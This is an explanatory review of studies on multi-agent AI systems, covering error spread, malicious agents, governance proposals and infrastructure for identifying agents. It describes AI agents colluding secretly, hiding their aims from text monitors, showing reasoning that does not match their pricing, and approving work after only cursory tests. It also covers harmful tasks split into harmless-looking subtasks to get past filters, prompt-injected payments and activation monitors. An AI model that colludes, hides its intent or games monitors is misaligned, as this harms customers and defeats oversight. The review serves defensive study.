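Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare a single agent with four kinds of group.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges text | How the group reaches an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | Nobody | A program joins the agents' answers without comparing them |
| Peers | Every agent with every other | The agents debate in rounds until they agree |
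| Orchestrator with workers | The orchestrator with each worker | The orchestrator divides the task, checks the results and merges them |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each worker, and some workers with each other | The orchestrator merges the results after the workers have also talked |

An orchestrator can reject a worker's result, just as a central shield can block an action, but it is not guaranteed to recognize a bad result.

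The researchers tested all five arrangements on six sets of tasks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so the agents in a group had to split the budget that a single agent could use alone.

### How mistakes spread

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Reasoning turns per task | Error amplification |
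|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Error amplification is an estimate, based on records of the agents' runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent agents had a value of 17.2, but they failed about 1.2 times as often as the single agent (63% of tasks compared with 53%).

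Independent agents did worst because no agent compared their answers, so every mistake reached the final result. An orchestrator can catch some mistakes before it merges the results, and peers can challenge each other. Overlooking information established earlier accounted for 24.1% of errors among independent agents, 11.2% among peers and 8.3% with an orchestrator.

This is some evidence that a central check limits the spread of honest mistakes. But error amplification did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues controlled for the other measurements. They also used one amplification value for each arrangement across all six sets of tasks, so the results cannot show whether mistakes spread differently in, say, programming and finance.

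### What coordination costs

A group with an orchestrator took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and solved about the same share of tasks. A formula fitted to the results gives about 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 turns for n agents, which would be 157 turns for ten agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit for agents that build applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups as coordination used more of them.

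The averages combine tasks with very different results. The next table shows how much each group's score differed from a single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent's score | Independent agents | Orchestrator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
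| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one worker can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. An orchestrator split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three workers, although the first two jobs were hardly necessary. Agents working as peers did better than those under an orchestrator on web research and office work, with gains of 9% and 6%.

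The most reliable pattern was that extra agents rarely helped when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The figure for command-line tasks is less certain because each combination covered only 20 of them. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) likewise recommends delegating only when a task's parts don't depend closely on each other, and warns that splitting a task can make failures harder to audit.

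### One faulty agent

In those experiments, all the agents were trying to do the task. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each group unreliable. They either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or corrupted a fifth of the lines in its messages. They tested six existing systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts, using the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

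Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in systems of peers and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. The agent at the top of a hierarchy usually saw several versions of an answer, so it could spot a bad one. Adding an inspector to correct messages and instructing agents to challenge each other together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the more vulnerable systems.

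The comparison favours hierarchies because the faulty agent was always a debater or a problem solver, never the judge at the top. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), attacks succeeded about twice as often when the malicious agent was at the centre as when it was elsewhere.

Newer work also finds that the way agents are arranged explains only part of a group's resistance to attack. *ACIArena* (2026), which places one malicious agent in several existing systems, reports that some systems seem robust only because they are too incompetent to carry out the malicious instructions. Counting successful attacks without also counting finished tasks would therefore be misleading, much as counting only collisions was for robots that avoided them by standing still.

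Groups without a coordinator have no central agent to compromise, but they can still be attacked. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with different owners that pass parts of a task to one another. A single malicious agent could make every task fail, or raise token use up to 7.7 times. The proposed defence keeps the work decentralized but adds a common check. Agents produce a cryptographically verified record of every action, and an auditor reads the records to find out who caused the harm.

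### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

A group can also do harm when all its agents work properly but the user's request is harmful. Hagag and colleagues gave harmful requests to 13 arrangements of agents that control a browser or desktop computer or write code. The table shows the results for GPT-4o in the browser and in coding, along with the share of ordinary tasks completed.

| Arrangement | Browser, harmful | Browser, ordinary | Code, harmful | Code, ordinary |
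|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 93% | 9% | 58% |
| Orchestrator with one worker | 5% | 83% | 14% | 60% |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38% | 95% | 26% | 42% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31% | 98% | 18% | 48% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 95% | 43% | 56% |
| Four specialists as peers | 7% | 81% | 21% | 54% |

In the browser, an orchestrator with two specialists did slightly better than a single agent on ordinary tasks but completed almost four times as many harmful ones. A developer who tested only ordinary tasks would have chosen the more dangerous design. But accuracy and safety don't always conflict. Peers that could read each other's full history completed 98% of ordinary browser tasks and only 8% of harmful ones.

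The orchestrator told each specialist to make a few clicks or fill in a form, and nothing in those instructions looked harmful. Peer agents saw the whole request and could refuse it. In the coding chain, each agent seems to have treated the previous agent's output as an ordinary specification.

No arrangement was safest in every setting. Of the three groups with four specialists, the one with an orchestrator was the most dangerous on browser tasks and the least dangerous on coding tasks. With 100 harmful browser tasks, chance could easily explain the difference between 7% for peers and 10% for a single agent, but not the difference between 10% and 38%.

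The model's own training mattered a lot. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the harmful coding tasks, whereas Llama 70B completed 27% alone and 42% with two specialists. But on desktop tasks, even strong models became more vulnerable when an orchestrator simply delegated the work.

Other studies examine how splitting a task into subtasks can hide harm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) divides 253 harmful tasks into about six subtasks each, so that no subtask contains everything that makes the task harmful. A filter that reads one subtask at a time therefore has little evidence of harm. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a computer-using agent that always refused when it worked alone and almost never refused inside a group. The paper concludes that subtasks hide the intent that would have alerted the agent. A checker may therefore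 need the user's original request as well as the subtasks. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) points out that most safety tests assume one model both plans and carries out the task.

### When well-behaved models form a team

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that testing each agent separately cannot, in general, establish that a group of agents is safe. A test that accepts every agent belonging to a safe pair can also accept two agents that are dangerous together.

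The proof shows that such groups are possible but doesn't establish that they are common. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 12 business tasks. In ten of these, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client whose goals invited misconduct, such as a bank that wanted higher profits from loans. In the other two, a software team had to weigh a business goal against safety.

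Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than single agents of the same model on business goals but lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider ethics, and agents who raised concerns were left out of later emails. In the software teams, reviewers often approved work after running only the existing tests.

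The gap varied by model and task. With Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consultancy and in one of the software tasks but stayed the same size in the other software task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap, though single GPT-4.1 agents already had low ethics scores.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Claude models and tried to close the gap. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, which was impossible. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 ×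 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

A single agent and a team of one manager and eight programmers each had to choose a compromise. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Opus 4.1, the difference was 5 points. But on a task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a team on another.

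The researchers tried several remedies:

- Programmers or the manager reviewed each piece of work, in some versions with instructions to look for safety problems.
- Every programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system.
- Programmers had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do.
- One programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.
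- The manager wrote a safety document for the whole team before dividing the work.

Combining a safety lead with a safety document worked most reliably. Review, shared responsibility and reporting to the manager did not work reliably. Reporting probably failed because a programmer who never runs the complete program has little to report. Combining a lead with a document resembles a central check, since one agent has a written rule and can see and change the whole system.

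Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but only 4 points more once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. This explanation fit the news task less well. All the evidence comes from Claude models, and the researchers treat a single agent's compromise as the target without showing that it is the right one.

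### Checking each agent or the whole exchange

A monitor can examine each agent separately or look for patterns across the group. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, developed AcMAS, a monitor that checks each agent's activations, the numbers inside the model as it writes. It first averages the activations of normal agents to get a reference μ. For an agent with activations h, it calculates

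δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

which is 0 when h and μ point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The monitor flags the agent when δ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.12 in the experiments.

The experiments compared AcMAS with G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, two detectors that treat the agents and their messages as a network. In one test, some agents received misleading instructions that looked like ordinary questions.

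| Detector | Agents take turns in rounds: detected / false alarms | Agents act at their own pace: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS, each agent's activations | 95% / 4% | 94% / 5% |
| G-Safeguard, network of messages | 82% / 20% | 55% / 45% |
| BlindGuard, network of messages | 63% / 30% | 42% / 52% |

The network detectors performed much worse when agents acted at their own pace, because the detectors are designed for agents that take turns. AcMAS does not depend on the order of messages, but it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that use another company's model over the internet normally don't have.

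A false-alarm rate of 5% per agent is high for a large group. If errors are independent, a check of 80 honest agents flags at least one of them 98% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸⁰), so how a system treats flagged agents matters a lot. AcMAS pushes a flagged agent's activations back towards normal and lets it answer again, and groups using it completed 98% of their tasks. Groups using G-Safeguard, which isolates flagged agents, completed 83%.

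Detecting agents that secretly work together is harder. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) combines activation scores from a whole group and reports almost perfect separation of colluding groups from honest ones. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that such results are misleading because every colluder in the tests was told to collude and no honest agent was, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the instruction.

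One study simulated committees of three to eight agents that debated for four rounds and then voted. Some agents, the colluders, received a secret instruction to push for the worse option. Others received the same instruction with a note saying that they had decided to refuse. The researchers' own version of the AcMAS monitor flagged 88% of the colluders, but also 85% of those who refused and 19% of ordinary honest agents. Such a monitor may be useful for finding agents that somebody has tried to corrupt, but it cannot distinguish those that complied from those that refused.

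The next table shows how many collusion attempts different detectors caught before the vote, with thresholds set to give false alarms on 1% of committees without active collusion.

| Detector | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Best reader of the agents' public positions | Public debate | 5% |
| Better of two language-model judges | Public debate | 25% |
| Probe trained on colluders, refusers and other honest agents | Activations | 86% |
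| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | Activations | 45% |

Text monitors did badly partly because in 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. The best probe is also weaker than the 86% suggests. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the secret instruction and private messages from the agents' context, the chance that the probe scored a random colluder higher than a random refuser fell from about 100% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

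Analyzing the agents as a group did not improve detection in this test. An alarm based only on the highest-scoring agent caught 86% of attempts, while two methods that searched for the most suspicious subgroup caught 85% and 76%. But each colluder had its own copy of the instruction, so detecting one was enough to detect the group.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high if collusion is rare. If 10 in every 1,000 committees collude, a monitor that catches 86% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 9 correct alarms and 10 false ones.

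Group-level monitoring should matter more when every agent looks normal on its own. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company with 45 customer-service agents, watched by three teams that never compare their data, so none of the teams could see a pattern that runs across all 45 agents. The argument is reasonable, but the example does not measure how much joint monitoring would catch.

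Statistical tests for such patterns can also mislead. In September 2026, the Nightingale Collective reported that thousands of agents, which described themselves as OpenAI models, had been writing to a small German-language wiki. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) first analysed the edits with an ordinary test for coordination and got a p-value of about 0.0005, which would normally count as strong evidence. The researchers then found four flaws in their approach, including circular reasoning in the test. Agents may edit the same page at the same time because they have the same task, rather than because they are coordinating.

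### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Sellers can jointly harm customers even when no single price looks wrong. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to collude.

The sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 10 that day, but the other responds with low prices and both earn nothing from then on. If each day's profit counts δ times as much as the previous day's, keeping the price high is worth 5/(1 − δ). This is at least 10 when δ is 0.5 or more, so patient sellers have no reason to undercut. With three sellers sharing the same total profit, each earns 3.33 a day at the high price, and δ has to be at least 0.67.

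One impatient seller could be enough to bring prices down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real sellers use different models, instructions and information. It tests whether such differences disrupt collusion, using agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, had nine language models set prices in simulated markets with two or three sellers. They examined whether each agent's written reasoning matched how it set prices and whether it reported its intentions honestly. The most collusive model stated that it meant to cooperate, but its reasoning did not match how it chose prices. The model whose reasoning matched best also kept prices above the competitive level. A monitor that checks only for dishonest reasoning would therefore miss some of the harm.

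The alternative is to check the outcome. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes statistical screens that look for suspiciously stable prices or bids across a market. These screens require data from several sellers, so a monitor attached to one agent cannot run them. They also require a good estimate of the competitive price, because sellers with the same costs may charge the same amount without colluding.

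## Proposals for governing many deployed AI agents

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that it books, buys and negotiates for its user. Muse may therefore end up negotiating with an agent another company built for another customer. Meta can change or switch off Muse but not the other agent, and no one can control both.

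Central shields, warehouse planners and orchestrators all depend on agents that accept their decisions. When agents belong to different owners, a safety rule needs other means of enforcement. The proposals fall into three groups:

- Developer duties: each developer makes its own agent safe through training, tests and limits on what the agent can do.
- Shared checkpoints: platforms, network gateways, registries or regulators check agents from many owners at points the agents have to pass through.
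- Common infrastructure: shared technical systems let strangers identify each other's agents, assign responsibility and undo harm.

### Making each agent safe

A developer can retrain its agent, test it before release and restrict its access to tools and data without any other company's cooperation. If an agent acting alone causes harm, it is also fairly clear who should have prevented the harm.

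Muse has protections of this kind. Each user's copy runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps it separate from the others. A second agent, Sentinel, helps stop Muse from acting online without the user's approval (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). Sentinel resembles a local shield, but it relies on an AI system's judgement instead of a proof.

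But checking an agent's actions against the user's wishes does not protect anyone else. For example, an agent asked for the best hotel deal might reserve rooms at 20 hotels and cancel 19 the day before. The user may have approved every step, but the hotels would have turned away other guests.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning each agent with its owner is not enough. It distinguishes three kinds of failure, and the table shows how they apply to agents like Muse.

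| Failure | Agents' goals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Two agents planning one family's holiday both book the flights |
| Conflict | Different | Agents for rival travellers reserve rooms they don't need, to be sure of getting one |
| Collusion | Different, but the agents cooperate where they should compete | Sellers' agents keep prices high |

Better training could reduce miscoordination. Conflict and collusion are harder for a developer to prevent, because they can arise even when each agent does exactly what its owner wants.

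Hammond and colleagues also identify seven conditions that make these failures more likely. One is selection pressure. If users prefer whichever agent wins the most negotiations, developers may unintentionally sell increasingly aggressive agents. Another is feedback between agents that adapt to each other, which can make their behaviour unpredictable even if each agent was stable in tests.

Developers mostly test their agents in isolation, while Hammond and colleagues want them to test agents in groups. The number of combinations makes this difficult. One agent from each of 20 developers makes 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and an update to one agent affects 19 of the pairs and 171 of the groups of three.

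### Checking agents where they meet

Developers could also miss a dangerous capability because no single agent has it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents. In its small-scale example, an orchestrator and three specialists write a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. If a network grew without a plan, nobody would have tested it as a whole.

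They therefore propose rules for the market in which agents trade services. An agent would go through several checks to complete one job:

1. The agent registers under a cryptographic identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. It also registers a role, such as data analyst, and the market gives it only the tools and data that the role requires.
2. Before a high-risk job, the agent deposits a bond.
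3. The market records the agent's actions in a log that nobody can secretly alter.
4. An AI judge compares the finished work with the contract, and the agent gets paid only if the work passes.
5. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to whoever suffered the harm or to an insurance pool.

Other rules apply to the whole market. Circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, would slow or stop activity if transactions between agents suddenly surged. A small charge for each interaction could keep agents from flooding each other with requests. If the charge were a tenth of a cent, an agent would pay 2 cents for 20 requests and $1,000 for a million.

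Monitors would look for groups of agents that start solving tasks none of their members can solve alone, or that accumulate unusual amounts of computing power. The market could then isolate such a group or cap its resources.

These market rules are one of four layers of defence, alongside minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Four layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.01% if their failures were independent. But if all four rely on the same AI model to recognize danger, one trick could get past every layer, and together they could miss as many as 10%.

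Tomašev and colleagues also propose a boundary around the market. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would verify transactions and messages before they had real effects. These restrictions don't fit an agent like Muse, which already sends emails and shops for its users. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) contrasts sealed markets built for safe experiments with the default trajectory, in which an agent economy emerges without a plan or a firm boundary.

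Human verification would be hard to sustain at this scale. If 10 million agents each made one transaction a day, and an outside reviewer needed a minute to check each one, checking them all would take more than 20,000 full-time reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that many of their measures still need to be developed. They report no experiments, so their paper gives no evidence of how well the layers would work together.

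### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests one kind of checkpoint, an enforcer that fines agents for colluding. In the simulation, language models run two firms that make the same two products. Each round, the firms decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The agents see past prices, quantities and profits but cannot send each other messages.

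The firms can earn more by dividing the market. Suppose a product's price is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If they compete, each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only the product that costs it less, it can earn 1,800 a round, and buyers pay 70 a unit instead of about 63.

The researchers compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the firms simply maximized profit. The second added a written ban on collusion to their instructions. The third combined published rules with automatic sanctions. A program with fixed thresholds checked public market data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, and a second program applied the penalty set by the published rules. Penalties began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Repeat offenders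 could be suspended from the market for several rounds, and firms that resumed competing could regain good standing.

Sanctions deter a firm that cares only about profit if

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the sanction's expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the example, Δπ is about 356 per round. If the enforcer catches collusion half the time, the sanction has to cost the firm at least 711.

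Each set of rules had 90 runs, divided among GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three possible pairs of these models.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Published rules and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion for every model and pair. The enforcer issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only 9 of the 90 runs had no penalty.

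This is good evidence that sanctions work better than instructions in this market. Some of the effect may come from feedback rather than fines, because firms facing sanctions also received a notice each round about their status and how to improve it.

It is less clear how much buyers would gain. The enforcer and the researchers both measured collusion by how far the firms specialized and how concentrated each product's market was. A firm that learned to avoid those patterns would score better on both measures, even if it found another way to keep prices high. The firms' total profit fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that.

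Unlike a shield, a sanction comes after the harm. That may be acceptable for high prices, since buyers can be compensated, but not for a collision. Sanctions also work only if offenders cannot escape them. Both firms in the simulation kept the same identity throughout, whereas an agent on the open internet might avoid a suspension by returning under a new name. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues have not yet tested larger markets, firms that can communicate, or firms that can enter and leave.

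Proposals also differ on secrecy. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), argues that publishing the rules separately from the agents' code lets regulators inspect them without seeing any company's private software. Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to keep their exact triggers hidden, because an agent that knows a threshold can stay just below it. A market could publish its rules and penalties but keep the detection thresholds secret, although the agents' owners would then find it harder to contest a fine.

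### Infrastructure that strangers can share

An enforcer can fine an owner only if it knows whose agent broke the rules. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems, separate from the agents, that would provide this information and several other services. The paper compares improving an agent to training a driver, and these systems to traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras.

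| Infrastructure | Purpose | What existed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Link an agent to a person or company | Banks' customer checks and website logins, but nothing comparable between agents |
| Certificates | Let others verify claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use | Developers' own claims and audits of companies |
| Agent IDs | Identify one running copy of an agent across services | Access tokens that each work for one service |
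| Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from people's | Early browsers and protocols for agents |
| Oversight layers | Flag risky actions so that a person or program can stop them | Features of some software for building agents |
| Communication protocols | Let agents from different companies exchange messages | Google's Agent2Agent protocol |
| Commitment devices | Hold agents to their agreements | Escrow, and smart contracts that carry out an agreement automatically |
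| Incident reports | Collect information about harm | Schemes that accept reports only from people |
| Rollbacks | Undo an agent's actions | Bank reversals, and software that can restore an earlier state |

Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page tricks a user's agent into sending $500 to a fraudster's agent. An oversight layer might flag the payment and ask the user to confirm it. If the layer missed the payment, the bank could reverse it. The ID of the fraudster's agent would link the payment to its activity on other services, including the activity of any agents it created to do parts of the job. An investigator with legal authority could then get the owner's name from whoever holds it. If the hidden instruction were spreading from agent to agent, a payment service could close its agent channel while continuing to serve people.

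Commitment devices address conflicts between owners. The travellers' agents that reserve too many hotel rooms could agree to book one room each, and each could put down a deposit that it loses if it breaks the agreement. No agent then has to trust the others or accept their orders.

Some of these systems, such as oversight layers and rollbacks, protect their users even if only one company adopts them. IDs and communication protocols are useful only if others recognize them, so they depend on large platforms and developers. Platforms could attract agents to special channels by offering faster access, but Chan and colleagues warned that this incentive could weaken once agents became good at using ordinary websites.

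Chan and colleagues proposed research directions but did not test them. Some of their proposals are routine in banking and on the internet, but that doesn't show they would work for millions of agents that act quickly and can create more agents.

### What official bodies have asked for

As Chan and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires that people be informed when they are interacting with an AI system, and an agent ID could help companies comply. This duty can apply to agents, but it applies to each system separately and doesn't cover what two agents do to each other. A person who learns that they are dealing with an AI system may still not know whose it is.

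In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

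These practices treat an organization's agents as a group. The organization should give each agent only the access it needs and route any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. It should also restrict communication between agents to intended channels, so that they cannot coordinate without permission. The agencies advise organizations to expect that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses, and to have a way of stopping them quickly. After an incident, the organization should contact those affected and notify the government.

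The agencies' definition of an incident leaves out some problems that arise between organizations. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that undermine its operator's limits. If an outsider tricks an agent with a malicious message, the agent's actions count as instructed, so they are not treated as the incident's main cause. If two sellers' agents keep prices high, their actions may not qualify either, because each agent can stay within its own operator's limits.

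NIST has also begun work that could support shared checkpoints. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argues for a strong identity foundation for agents, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continues NIST's series on the subject. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft set of terms for attacks on AI agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. Organizations need common terms before they can compare incidents, though the draft imposes no requirements.

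*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) focuses more on the whole system of agents. It calls for infrastructure to identify them and institutions that reward self-interested agents for cooperating. It also says infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm is less mature. But it is a list of research priorities, so it doesn't require anyone to build these things.

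The practical demands in these documents apply to individual providers and operators, while interaction between agents with different owners remains mostly a research topic.

### Concentrated power, surveillance and shared failures

Whoever runs a gateway or registry has power over every owner who needs to use it. For example, a registry operator could shut out a competitor by cancelling its agents' identities. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their market needs some central enforcement, but they warn that powerful people or a group of agents could take control of it and then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

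One proposal is to divide authority among several independent bodies that could each investigate and intervene, while licensed private auditors and insurers compete to certify that agents meet public standards. But competition can also reward lenient auditors. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. There is evidence that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one. Somebody would therefore have to supervise the auditors, which would bring back some central power.

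Relying on developers also leaves power concentrated. One company can change the behaviour of millions of agents with a single update. A dominant developer could also build an ID or reputation system that doesn't recognize competitors' agents. The EU's Digital Markets Act has encouraged large platforms to work with competing services, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agent infrastructure.

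Identity systems create a risk of surveillance. They could expose whistleblowers and other people who need anonymity, and criminals could use leaked records to find agents worth attacking. Chan and colleagues reply that linking an agent to a person doesn't require making the person's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorized parties, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. This protects ordinary users from each other but makes the intermediary a valuable target. The case for identity checks is therefore stronger for agents that move money than for agents that only read web pages.

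Shared systems can also fail for everyone at once. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. The protocol that directs internet traffic let any network claim a route to another, and nobody could verify the claim. A verifiable version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it. Agents could get stuck with a weak protocol in the same way, because an owner who switches early loses contact with everyone who hasn't switched.

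Limits on each agent can still work when a shared system fails, provided they don't depend on it. This is a good reason to keep checks like Sentinel even where agents pass through a common gateway, with a clear rule for whether the check or the gateway takes precedence.

### Free-riding and unclear liability

Without shared enforcement, careful developers pay for safety measures that others skip. Suppose a safety check costs 2 cents per task and prevents an average of 5 cents of harm to other people. Society gains 3 cents from the check, but a developer that drops it saves 2 cents and can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safer agents could be outcompeted in this way. Similarly, the only shielded agent in a group can earn less than the others.

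Liability could change the incentive by making developers pay for harm that investigators trace to their agents. If investigators can trace a share r of the harm, dropping the check costs the developer an average of 5r cents per task, so keeping it is cheaper only if r is more than 40%. Agent IDs could raise r, but without liability they give developers no reason to be careful.

Customers and insurers could add to the pressure. An agent might refuse to deal with uncertified agents, much as browsers warn people about insecure websites, and insurers could charge more to cover risky ones. Both responses require reliable estimates of risk, but Tomašev and colleagues say these are not always possible for complex tasks.

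Rollbacks can make free-riding worse. If banks always reverse an agent's mistaken payments, its developer and user have less reason to prevent them. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay for insurance, possibly with a deductible so that they still bear part of the loss.

Even a complete record of what happened may not settle who should pay. Suppose a traveller's agent hires a booking agent, which relies on false information from a third agent, and the traveller loses $1,000. The logs could record every step and still leave it unclear whether the booking agent should have noticed the error. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems do not resolve such questions.

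Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single legal entity rather than holding its employees liable. But three agents that worked together on one booking may not have a shared registered identity or shared assets, as a firm does. If the booking goes wrong, bonds or compulsory insurance could at least compensate the traveller while the agents' owners dispute how much each of them owes.

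Any of these rules would be hardest to enforce on agents that run on their owners' computers. No cloud provider or developer can monitor these agents, so evidence of their behavior would have to come from the people and agents they deal with.
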